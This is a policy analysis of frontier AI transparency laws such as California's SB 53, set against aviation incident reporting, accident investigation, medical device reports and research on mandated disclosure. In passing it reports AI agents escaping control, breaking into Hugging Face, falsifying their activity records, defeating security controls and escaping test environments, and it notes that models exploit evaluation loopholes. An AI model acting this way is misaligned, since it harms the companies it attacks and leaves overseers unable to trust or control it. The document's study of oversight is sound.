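### Confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

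The Federal Aviation Administration, America's aviation regulator, started a reporting scheme in 1975. It soon decided that pilots would report more freely to an organisation that couldn't punish them, so NASA has run the scheme since 1976. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. It removes identifying details, sends out alerts about urgent hazards and publishes many of the reports.

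A person who reports a violation of the flying rules can avoid a fine or suspension if:

- they report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found them in violation during the previous five years.

The FAA can still record the violation. It generally can't use the NASA report as evidence, though reports of accidents and crimes get no protection.

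Regulators could copy NASA's neutral role, its attention to near misses and its rapid alerts. The competitors in the monitoring example need such an alert. Anonymity would be much harder to copy because the United States has more than 800,000 pilots but only a few frontier developers. A report describing 1,200 escaped agents would identify the company even without its name. The test of whether a violation was inadvertent also suits a pilot who misreads a chart better than a company that decides to run tests with weakened safeguards.

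A reporting scheme for individual engineers would avoid part of this problem. The largest developers employ thousands of people, so a neutral body could often conceal which engineer had reported a mistake, even if people could guess the company. SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the act, but it does not clearly cover an engineer who reports a mistake that is neither.

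### Independent accident investigation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American aviation accidents and serious accidents in other forms of transport. It became fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975. It publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it can't write regulations or fine anyone. The Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it. The board has made more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967, and the recipients have acted on about four in five.

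The NTSB's model suits frontier AI better than anonymous reporting because it doesn't depend on hiding who was involved. The public knows which airline crashed, and the NTSB names it. The law also bars the use of the board's conclusions in lawsuits for damages, although claimants can prove the underlying facts in other ways. An AI investigation board could publish a full account of a break-in and leave the Attorney General to make a separate case.

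The main difference between investigating air crashes and AI incidents is the evidence. Airliners must carry flight recorders built to survive a crash, whereas an AI developer may overwrite its logs or retrain the model before investigators arrive. An AI board would therefore need a rule requiring developers to preserve evidence, as LawAI proposes. The NTSB relies on technical help from the manufacturers it investigates, and an AI board would depend on developers even more, because few outsiders know how their internal systems work.

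The NTSB has about 400 staff and an annual budget of around $140 million. An investigation board for a handful of AI companies could be far smaller but would still need more than the two positions proposed for Cal OES. A single federal board would make more sense than three state boards competing for the same investigators.

### Reports on medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives more than two million reports a year about problems with medical devices. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that would likely cause either if it happened again. Most reports go into a public database that names the manufacturer and the product.

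The malfunction test would be a useful model for reporting near misses in AI. In the monitoring example, officials would ask whether the same behaviour could cause serious harm if it happened again, instead of waiting for an injury. A developer would still have to use its judgement, but it would be judging a specific event instead of estimating an increase in catastrophic risk. The FDA, unlike Cal OES, can also require a manufacturer to answer follow-up questions.

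Medical device problems have long been under-reported to the FDA. In 1986 Congress's audit office found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the agency, and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. Congress extended the reporting duty to hospitals in 1990, but the FDA still warns that nobody can use the number of reports to calculate how often a device fails. Cal OES should attach a similar warning to its annual summary, since a year without reports could mean that developers had no incidents, missed them or decided that they didn't qualify for reporting.

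Users can report some problems that a manufacturer misses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. SB 53 follows this advice, but the benefit will be small if Cal OES doesn't read the voluntary reports. Users also can't see what happens to models inside a company.

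The FDA's statistical methods transfer less well to AI. Analysts can search two million reports for a device that fails unusually often, but with five reports from three AI companies, they would learn more by investigating each incident thoroughly.

Grouping reports can also hide a pattern from the public. In 2019 journalists revealed that since 2016 the FDA had let manufacturers file more than a million reports in summaries outside the public database. The agency ended the programme and released the data. The EU's Code also lets companies combine similar incidents in a single report, so the AI Office should at least require them to state how many incidents each report covers.

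### Learning and punishing

A company will be more open with a regulator that only wants to learn from its mistakes, but it may also have less reason to avoid them. Fines give it a reason, but they also discourage it from reporting near misses that officials would otherwise never discover. The FAA's decision to hand its incident reporting scheme to NASA is good evidence that separating learning from punishment can help.

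California has separated receiving reports from enforcement on paper, since Cal OES receives the reports and the Attorney General sues. But SB 53 doesn't stop Cal OES from passing on a report or the Attorney General from using it in court, so the separation gives developers little reassurance. The cybersecurity centre that hosts the portal also includes representatives of the Attorney General and the FBI. They don't automatically get access to incident reports, but developers' lawyers will notice their presence. Illinois separates the two roles even less.

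In the EU, the Commission receives reports through the AI Office and also imposes fines. Its power to demand information is for checking compliance, so even a technical question about an incident could lead to a penalty.

One body can both review incident reports and enforce the rules if clear rules limit how it uses what it learns. In another American programme, the FAA reviews reports from airline staff together with the airline and usually the employees' union. It generally takes no enforcement action over an error that it learns about only from an accepted report, but this protection does not cover crimes or deliberate disregard for safety.

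A safe harbour for AI developers could set similar conditions. It would cover a near miss that injured nobody if the developer reported it promptly and fully and kept the evidence, but not a false report, a deliberate breach of the developer's framework or a repeat of the same failure within five years. People harmed by a later incident could still sue.

The main objection to leniency for companies that report incidents is that a company could run careless tests and escape punishment the first time an agent escaped. Despite this risk, leniency is probably justified for near misses that officials would not otherwise hear about. The case for it is much weaker for incidents that injure people, because victims, journalists or the police are likely to reveal those anyway.

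California would need a new statute to create an effective safe harbour. SB 53 doesn't penalise an incident as such, so protection from its penalties would not be enough. The larger threat comes from older laws, such as those behind California's suit against OpenAI, and Cal OES can't promise that the Attorney General won't use them. The Commission could start sooner by publishing a policy on when it would reduce or waive fines for providers that report promptly and fully.

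## Whether mandated disclosure changes what companies do

Disclosure rules have made companies in several industries safer or cleaner, but researchers dispute some of the best-known results, and hospital report cards seem to have harmed some patients. For frontier AI, most of the evidence concerns what companies publish. Nobody appears to have shown yet that the transparency laws have led a developer to test its models more thoroughly, protect them better or delay a dangerous release.

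### How publishing a fact could change conduct

Suppose a developer has to disclose publicly that outside testers got around its new model's biological safeguards in six hours. This could lead to better safeguards in several ways.

Customers and investors might react to a disclosure. For example, a hospital could buy a competitor's model, or a fund could sell the developer's shares. Legislators often have customers in mind. When California was considering AB 2013, its law on training data, an Assembly committee argued that people couldn't make informed purchases without knowing what data had gone into a product, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026).

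Journalists, campaigners and the developer's own staff might also press for a fix. Executives who had never asked how long the safeguards would hold would see the figure before the public did, so they might improve it before the release. Regulators might use the result to decide which company to investigate first.

### Results from other industries

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. In response, Congress required mine owners that report to the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. A federal website already carried the same records, so the law only put them where investors would see them.

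Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines whose owners report to the SEC with mines whose owners don't. Relative to the comparison mines, citations for safety violations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%. Coal mines also produced less per hour worked, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. When a company reported that inspectors had found an imminent danger, its share price fell by 0.41% on average, and mutual funds reduced their holdings.

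The main doubt is whether the SEC-registered companies responded to the reporting requirement or to public anger over the disaster, which may have put more pressure on them than on other companies. Christensen and colleagues tested this by looking at a 2006 safety law that followed similar accidents but applied to every mine. Mines owned by SEC-registered companies responded to that law in the same way as other mines, which makes public anger a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

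**Workplace penalties.** In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) compared the effects of cases just above the cutoff with those just below it. Employers didn't know about the cutoff, so chance largely determined which side a case fell on.

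In *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020), Johnson found that violations at nearby workplaces in the same industry fell by 73% after an OSHA press release. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same reduction. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), put the number at 40 or more, so the estimate depends heavily on the method. The improvement appeared only where unions were strong, probably because workers there could use the bad publicity to demand safer conditions.

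In January 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used three years of inspections and tax records, along with differences in when cities in the county made display compulsory, to measure the effect. The cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B.

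However, inspectors may have become more generous. The share of restaurants with an A grade rose from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. A television exposé of dirty kitchens prompted the rule two months before it took effect, and the exposé alone may have frightened restaurants into cleaning up.

American drinking water suppliers must give their customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations, and larger suppliers must mail it. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and found that requiring larger suppliers to mail the report cut their violations by 30% to 44%. Households can rarely switch suppliers, so the improvement probably came from complaints or managers' fear of embarrassment rather than lost sales.

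The study was limited to one state. In *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) examined the whole country and also found that disclosure reduced violations, with no sign that suppliers had neglected less visible standards as a result. But suppliers generally collect the water samples themselves, so the violation records depend partly on how carefully they look for problems.

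Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared American states before and after they required companies to tell people about data breaches. They estimated that these laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. Some of that reduction may have come from victims freezing their accounts rather than companies improving their security. Victims also often don't know how a thief got their details.

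Downar and colleagues (2021) found that companies required to publish their carbon emissions under a 2013 British rule cut those emissions by about 8% compared with similar European companies, without a significant fall in profit margins. Britain also raised the carbon price for power stations that year, which makes the effect of disclosure harder to isolate. In the United States, Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon linked state rules on disclosing fracking chemicals to lower levels of drilling-related salts in nearby rivers, though other drilling rules were changing too.

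### Where disclosure failed or did harm

Jin and Leslie reported the most influential finding about restaurant grades, that the grades cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. Almost 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted similar grades, and officials and commentators often cited the finding in the debates.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26. It found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state a few years before the grades began, so admissions were already falling. The original method also produced the same apparent effect in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading.

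Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in their reply, but acknowledged that the fall in illness in Los Angeles was clear only in comparison with central and northern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. The data may never settle the matter. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues warned that better methods could not detect even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks account for most admissions. The dispute also affects the finding on hygiene scores, because Jin and Leslie had used the fall in illness as evidence that inspectors had not simply become more lenient.

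Hospital report cards had a worse outcome. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery. Surgeons can improve their published rate by refusing the sickest patients. Suppose 90 of a surgeon's 100 patients each have a 2% risk of dying and the other ten each have a 20% risk. The expected death rate is 3.8%, but turning away those ten lowers it to 2% without making the surgery any better. Both states adjusted the rates for patients' health, but surgeons can see signs of danger that the adjustment misses.

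Dranove and colleagues (2003) compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere. They found that hospitals shifted surgery towards healthier patients and sicker patients had worse results. They concluded that, at least in the short run, the report cards had done more harm than good. An AI developer could similarly choose only the tests its model is likely to pass, or only outside testers who are easy to satisfy.

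Self-reported figures can also improve faster than conduct. American factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals since the late 1980s, and the reported total fell by close to half over the following decade. Factories estimated many of these figures and could lower them by changing how they calculated them. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors, which did not show falls as large as those reported for lead and nitric acid. Stricter pollution laws also took effect in those years, so disclosure may have caused little of even the genuine reductions.

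The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make the broadest case against disclosure mandates, which they have called a "spectacular failure". They argue that people receive far more disclosures than they can read, lack the knowledge to use them and end up making much the same decisions. Legislators keep adding mandates because these cost the government little and offend few people. Some studies support this pessimism. Ho and colleagues cite research finding that nursing home ratings had only a "minimal" effect on which homes patients chose, and that the effect of grades given to schools on house prices faded with time.

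This criticism is strongest for documents that ordinary people must read before a complicated decision, such as a mortgage agreement. It is weaker for mine-safety reports, which worked through professional investors, and for OSHA's press releases, which seem to have worked through unions. Few members of the public will read a system card, but an expert, a journalist or a large customer may read it for them. The complaint that disclosures become a legal formality is a stronger objection for frontier AI, since a developer can satisfy SB 53 with a vague framework and a short summary.

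### Conditions for success, applied to frontier AI

Four conditions help explain why some of these rules worked better than others: companies reported comparable measures, the audience could act on the information, someone verified it, and companies faced consequences for bad results.

**Comparable measures.** Los Angeles restaurants all received grades on the same scale, and federal inspectors applied the same rules to every mine. Frontier developers, by contrast, choose their own tests. If one reports that its model completed 20% of a hacking test and another reports 40% on a different test, the second model may still be less dangerous, because its test may have been easier. The problem has been growing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. SB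 53 prescribes no common test, so frontier AI largely fails this condition.

Disclosure is more likely to change what a company does when its audience can act on it. Diners can choose another restaurant the same evening, but the victims of a biological attack planned with an AI model may never have bought anything from its developer. Employees may be better placed than customers to demand changes. Johnson's findings suggest that publicity works best when workers have bargaining power, and skilled AI researchers have plenty because they are scarce. Investors can also react, though mainly to dangers that threaten the company's value. None of these groups can respond to the summaries of internal use, which are confidential.

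The mining and workplace rules publicised violations that government inspectors had found. Reports from frontier developers are more like factories' reports of toxic releases, because in both cases the company measures its own performance. Bommasani and colleagues point to consumer products and energy, where companies' expertise was useful to policymakers but others had to verify the companies' safety claims.

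*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) is more optimistic about self-reporting. It argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead because their reports leave a written record that regulators can use if a claim later proves false. That record is useful only if somebody investigates, which the Illinois audits and the AI Office's testing powers should make more likely.

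A restaurant with a poor grade loses customers, but an AI developer that reports a frightening result about its model may gain them. When OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, it was describing a dangerous capability that cybersecurity companies want to buy. SB 53 adds no penalty for releasing a model that its developer has reported to be dangerous, unless the developer's own framework forbids the release.

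Disclosing safeguard failures is more likely to change companies' conduct than disclosing dangerous abilities, because hardly any legitimate customer wants safeguards that fail. If the same independent team tested every developer's safeguards, customers and employees could easily compare how long each developer's safeguards withstood the tests.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, has tracked AI companies' disclosures since 2023. A company earns one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses about a leading model, from training data to how it enforces its rules for users. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes all three editions.

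| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Who gathered the information | The researchers | The companies, in reports to the researchers | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |
| Criteria | The original 100 | The same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted and 55 new |

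The rise in 2024 was partly a real increase in disclosure. The researchers asked companies to submit reports, and on average each company published new information relevant to about 17 of the 100 criteria. The companies did this within months and without being legally required to, so a public ranking and a direct request can produce more disclosure, at least for a time.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers had made several criteria stricter. For example, a company could no longer earn a point by saying that its model was capable of "text generation". Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* gives the same caution about the overall fall, and reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. Mistral's fell by 37 points, perhaps partly because it wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025.

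Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Voluntary disclosure may therefore be hard to sustain, which is an argument for a legal duty to disclose.

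The biggest American developers scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low rank but gain little from a high one. Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than others, but this doesn't show that the Code made them more open, because companies that already disclosed more may have been more willing to sign.

The index measures disclosure rather than safety. IBM received the record score of 95 partly because it disclosed things that no other company did. A company could explain its data, energy use and organisation in full and still release a dangerous model. The 2025 edition came out just before SB 53 took effect, so it is more useful as a baseline than as a test of the law.

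### Developers before and after SB 53

SB 53 has produced new documents, including the frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote to comply with it. The law had less to do with the general spread of safety frameworks, which began earlier. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, before the law took effect.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) examined whether companies tell readers what they change in these frameworks. Zhu compared successive versions commitment by commitment, then checked each material change against the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. A change counted as silent unless that account made clear which commitment had changed and in which direction.

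Across eight revisions, 64% of the material changes were silent. The figure fell to 30% under a looser test, which counted a change as disclosed if the company's account mentioned only the general kind of commitment affected. Changes that weakened or removed a commitment were silent more often (70%) than those that strengthened one (52%). For example, when Google DeepMind dropped the numerical benchmark from its threshold for automated AI research, it announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

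| | Revisions before 1 January 2026 | Revisions after that date |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions with an account | 3 | 5 |
| Material changes | 153 | 239 |
| Silent changes | 60% | 67% |
| Silent changes, looser test | 23% | 35% |

These figures do not show that SB 53 made companies less open. Only two companies appear in both columns, and the share of silent changes fell from 75% to 48% at Google DeepMind but rose from 56% to 67% at Anthropic. The later group also includes Naver, a South Korean company that may not have trained a frontier model, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic treats as a voluntary document outside SB 53. If both are excluded, the later group's share is 66%, so they don't explain the lack of improvement.

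The comparison also excludes xAI, which published no account of its revisions. Zhu counted 44 material changes in its June 2026 framework, a version the Future of Life Institute missed in its July index. More than half weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. If xAI used this framework to comply with SB 53, it may have broken the law's rule on justifying material changes. If all of xAI's changes count as silent, the overall shares become 69% before January 2026 and 72% after.

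The coding is another reason for caution. Zhu used Claude models for the first pass and the reliability checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models agreed well on which changes were material but less well on whether a company had announced them. Using models made by Anthropic, one of the companies studied, could also introduce a bias that checks by other Claude models would miss.

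The law may require the wrong thing. A company can justify a revision in general terms without listing the commitments it changed, and Zhu found that longer explanations did little to help. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of several revisions, which let readers see every change. Zhu recommends requiring developers to list each material change and whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. This would take little work and make it harder for a company to weaken its framework unnoticed, though the company could still do so openly.

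### Safer conduct

Few events since January 2026 help show whether SB 53 has made developers more careful. The law did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause in February or OpenAI from losing control of its agents in July. But nobody knows what the companies would have done without it, and a safety rule can reduce accidents without stopping all of them.

The best example of a company changing its conduct after publicity is OpenAI, which says it strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in. But the publicity didn't come from a report under SB 53, and OpenAI had good reasons of its own to prevent another break-in.

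A study as convincing as the one on mines would need a comparison group. Almost every large frontier developer does business in California, so few comparable companies fall outside SB 53. The nearest substitute would be developers whose models exceed the EU's compute threshold but not the states', because they have duties under EU law but not under California's. But so few models exceed the states' threshold that researchers could easily mistake one company's policy change for an effect of the law.

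Researchers would also need a measure of safety that doesn't come from the developers. The time the same outside team needs to get around the safeguards on each new model would be a better measure than the number of reported incidents, which can rise because of better monitoring. The UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours for GPT-5.5. If equally skilled testers with the same access needed six days for later models, that would be evidence of better safeguards, though researchers would still have to work out whether disclosure caused the improvement.

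## Whether disclosure laws lead to stronger rules

Disclosure laws could make AI safer indirectly, by giving legislators the evidence and political support to pass stricter rules later. SB 53's supporters used this argument to justify starting with a modest law. But a modest law could also satisfy the demand for action and so delay a stronger one. Since SB 53 passed, Illinois has added a mandatory audit, and California officials have recommended safety standards set by the state. However, the main public trigger for California's change of course was a series of hacking incidents. These included the Hugging Face break-in, which state officials said OpenAI did not have to report.

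### The argument for starting with disclosure

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (Bommasani et al., June 2025) argues that developers know the most about their models' risks, so policymakers need access to that knowledge to regulate well. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the report after he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. It cites the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. If cigarette companies had been required to publish their research, governments could have acted on it sooner.

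Singer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to SB 53, which they see as a way to gather evidence for later policies. They write that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". Singer helped write both reports, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the group behind the first, helped write the second, so the two are not independent endorsements.

Support also comes from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Disclosure also costs companies less than most other duties, so fewer of them have reason to fight it.

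An example shows when it is worth waiting for evidence. Suppose a safeguard would cost developers $200 million a year and has a 30% chance of preventing $600 million of harm a year.

- Requiring it now has an expected value of 0.3 × $600 million − $200 million, a loss of $20 million a year.
- If a year of disclosures reveals whether it works, the legislature can require it only if it does. The expected gain is then 0.3 × ($600 million − $200 million), or $120 million a year from the second year.

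The gain disappears if the disclosures don't provide an answer, and halves if the legislature has only a 50% chance of acting on it. Waiting also looks worse when the possible harm is larger. If the safeguard could prevent $2 billion of harm a year, requiring it immediately would bring an expected gain of $400 million in the first year. Waiting would give up that gain to save an expected $140 million a year afterwards, and those savings would take almost three years to make up for it.

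A legislature can also require safeguards and disclosure together. California left out audits and reports of near misses, but these also produce evidence, so the argument for learning first does not justify omitting them.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions and let the state judge whether those were adequate. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor".

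| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Precautions | A safety protocol before training, cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the model down | The developer describes its own approach and must follow it |
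| Dangerous models | No release if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Outside checks | A third-party auditor; the Attorney General could request unredacted records | No audit |
| Regulator | A Board of Frontier Models, which could update the bill's scope | Cal OES receives reports; the Department of Technology advises on scope |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for repeat offences | Up to $1 million per violation |

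Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $30 million for a model trained with $300 million worth of computing. The developer would have faced this penalty only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety.

Newsom agreed in his veto message that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how they were used. He said this could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models became just as dangerous. He wanted a law based on evidence about how AI was developing.

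SB 53 did little to answer the objection about scope. It kept the compute threshold and added a revenue test for the heavier duties, even though Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. It does more to meet Newsom's demand for evidence, because it requires companies to provide some.

### What SB 53 lost on the way

In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved a much stronger version of SB 53 by 10 votes to none. Legislators then narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns.

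| | Earlier versions | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Updating who counts as a large developer | The Attorney General, by regulation | The legislature, by passing a new law |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million |
| Stolen model weights | Reportable without any harm | Reportable only after a death or injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable after death, injury or financial damage | Reportable only after death or injury |
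| Deception of the developer | Reportable unless it occurred in a test designed to elicit it | Also has to show materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The July version would also have required developers to disclose how much access outside testers had before release and any limits on what the testers could say. These disclosures would have helped readers interpret a claim that a government institute had tested a model's safeguards. If releasing a model posed a catastrophic risk, the developer would have had to explain why it was going ahead.

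One change broadened the law by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in the July version to more than 50 in the final one. But the July definition had covered harm from either a single incident or a "scheme, or course of conduct", so thousands of linked frauds might have counted as a catastrophe.

The committee had delayed the audits until 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. Legislators could have kept the requirement, which would have cost developers nothing for the first four years, and repealed it if too few auditors had appeared by 2030.

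SB 53's narrower incident definitions probably mattered most in July 2026. OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their activity records, and under the bill's July 2025 text the state would not have had to show that this materially increased catastrophic risk. Hugging Face's cost of dealing with the attack might also have counted as financial damage from a loss of control. OpenAI would therefore have found it much harder to argue that it had nothing to report. Legislators made the bill easier to accept partly by removing reporting requirements that would have produced the evidence its supporters wanted.

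### Supporters and opponents

Wiener said SB 53 would show that "safety does not stifle success". Anthropic, which also supported the bill, preferred federal regulation but said AI development would not pause until Washington reached agreement. It praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Anthropic told legislators the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, and that without such a law, competition might lead companies to cut back on safety and disclosure.

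Anthropic's letter shows both the bill's appeal and its weakness, since a law that formalises existing practice is easy to obey but changes little. SB 53 also did not remove the competitive pressure. Five months after Newsom signed it, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, partly because competitors might continue.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should handle such risks. The Assembly committee's September list of supporters and opponents of SB 53 does not include OpenAI.

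The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it further. They complained that:

- it ignored small developers whose models could be just as dangerous;
- it didn't clarify who was responsible when another company modified a model;
- the summaries of internal use could attract criminals and foreign spies;
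- a paperwork error could cost $1 million.

The groups also wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. Addressing their first complaint would have broadened the law, while addressing the others would have weakened it. The concessions had not won the groups over by the September hearing, although the committee noted that some may not have had time to update their positions. The changes may have mattered more to Newsom, who had already vetoed one of Wiener's bills.

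### The objection that disclosure is already too much

Some critics thought even SB 53 went too far. *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, from the free-market think tank R Street, warns that detailed transparency reports could be expensive to produce and could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. SB 53 protects whistleblowing about a "specific and substantial danger", a test the trade associations called inherently subjective.

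SB 53 is vague in places, but vagueness often helps the developer, and the law's redaction rules address much of the concern about revealing secrets. Compliance costs were low for most large developers because they had little new to write.

Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) raise a constitutional objection in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have inferred that a state may not burden that trade excessively. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI bills such as those in California and New York impose costs far outside the state that outweigh the benefits within it. This argument is fairly weak against a duty to publish a document, but it would be more serious against an order to shut down a model that people use in all 50 states.

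### Why a weak law might delay a strong one

Nebhnani, in *Is this the Ceiling or the Beginning?*, asks whether California's disclosure laws will lead to better oversight or become a ceiling by pacifying critics and protecting the status quo. Once a law exists, legislators can tell worried voters that they have dealt with the problem, and companies can ask for time to see how it works before the state adds anything. Nebhnani notes that California made a similar choice on companion chatbots, where it settled for disclosures and some safeguards instead of banning minors from using a chatbot unless the company could prove it was safe.

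Nebhnani argues that the outcome depends on whether officials compare the reports they receive with independent benchmarks, order more tests where necessary and act on serious failures. SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to order tests, and the governor's 2026–27 budget request included only two positions for the office's work under the law.

A weak law can also make a stronger one easier to pass. It defines basic terms, identifies the companies it covers and makes some officials responsible for the subject. Legislators can then amend the existing law instead of drafting a new one. Both effects can occur at once, so the existence of SB 53 alone doesn't show whether disclosure laws lead to stronger rules.

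### New York and Illinois

New York's experience supports the prediction that disclosure laws act as a ceiling on later rules. After California enacted SB 53, Governor Kathy Hochul chose its weaker text over her own legislature's bill. Industry lobbying might have weakened the bill anyway, but Hochul could now describe the weaker version as matching California. New York still kept its shorter reporting deadline.

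Illinois is the best evidence that disclosure laws lead to stronger rules. Its legislators used the same template but added the kind of audit that California had removed, with audits starting two years earlier than California had planned. The governor signed the act several days before the agents broke into Hugging Face, so that incident can't have prompted the audit requirement. Legislators are also unlikely to have learned from reports made under SB 53, because California had published none. It is more likely that having a template left them free to argue about what to add.

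### California changes course

After the break-in, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53. It may have concluded that the risks had grown, or it may have wanted to influence rules it expected anyway. The state was also investigating the company.

Newsom signed the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. The order gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to state law on four subjects:

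1. placing independent verification organisations inside large developers' laboratories for periodic audits and tests;
2. independent verification of safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
3. a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works;
4. a wider definition of a critical safety incident that would cover the losses of control reported that year.

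It also brought forward the deadline for the rules on designating verification organisations by eight months, to 1 May 2027, but it imposed no new duty on developers.

SB 1047 had included audits and a shutdown capability. In *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, Kuang (2026) attributed Newsom's change of mind to growing public alarm. Besides the hacking incidents, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could "kill all humans", and several industry leaders had endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow development.

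The agency's recommendations, which the Governor of California released on 18 November, went further than the order asked. The state would set minimum safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Developers would need verified plans to contain and shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Unlike SB 1047, the recommendations would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

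The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) collects reactions from supporters. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of frontier AI, welcomed a proposal to classify companies that spend heavily on AI research as large developers, whatever their revenue. This change would close a gap in SB 53 for well-funded start-ups with few sales. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought the section on incident reporting was close to what he would have recommended. The governor's office chose these comments, so they are a poor guide to how much opposition the proposals will face.

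### Whether the reports drove the change

Newsom's order refers to revelations about people apparently trying to make bioweapons with AI products, and about AI agents defeating security controls and hacking other companies, in some cases undetected for months. The November announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments. Neither document mentions any report that a developer filed under SB 53.

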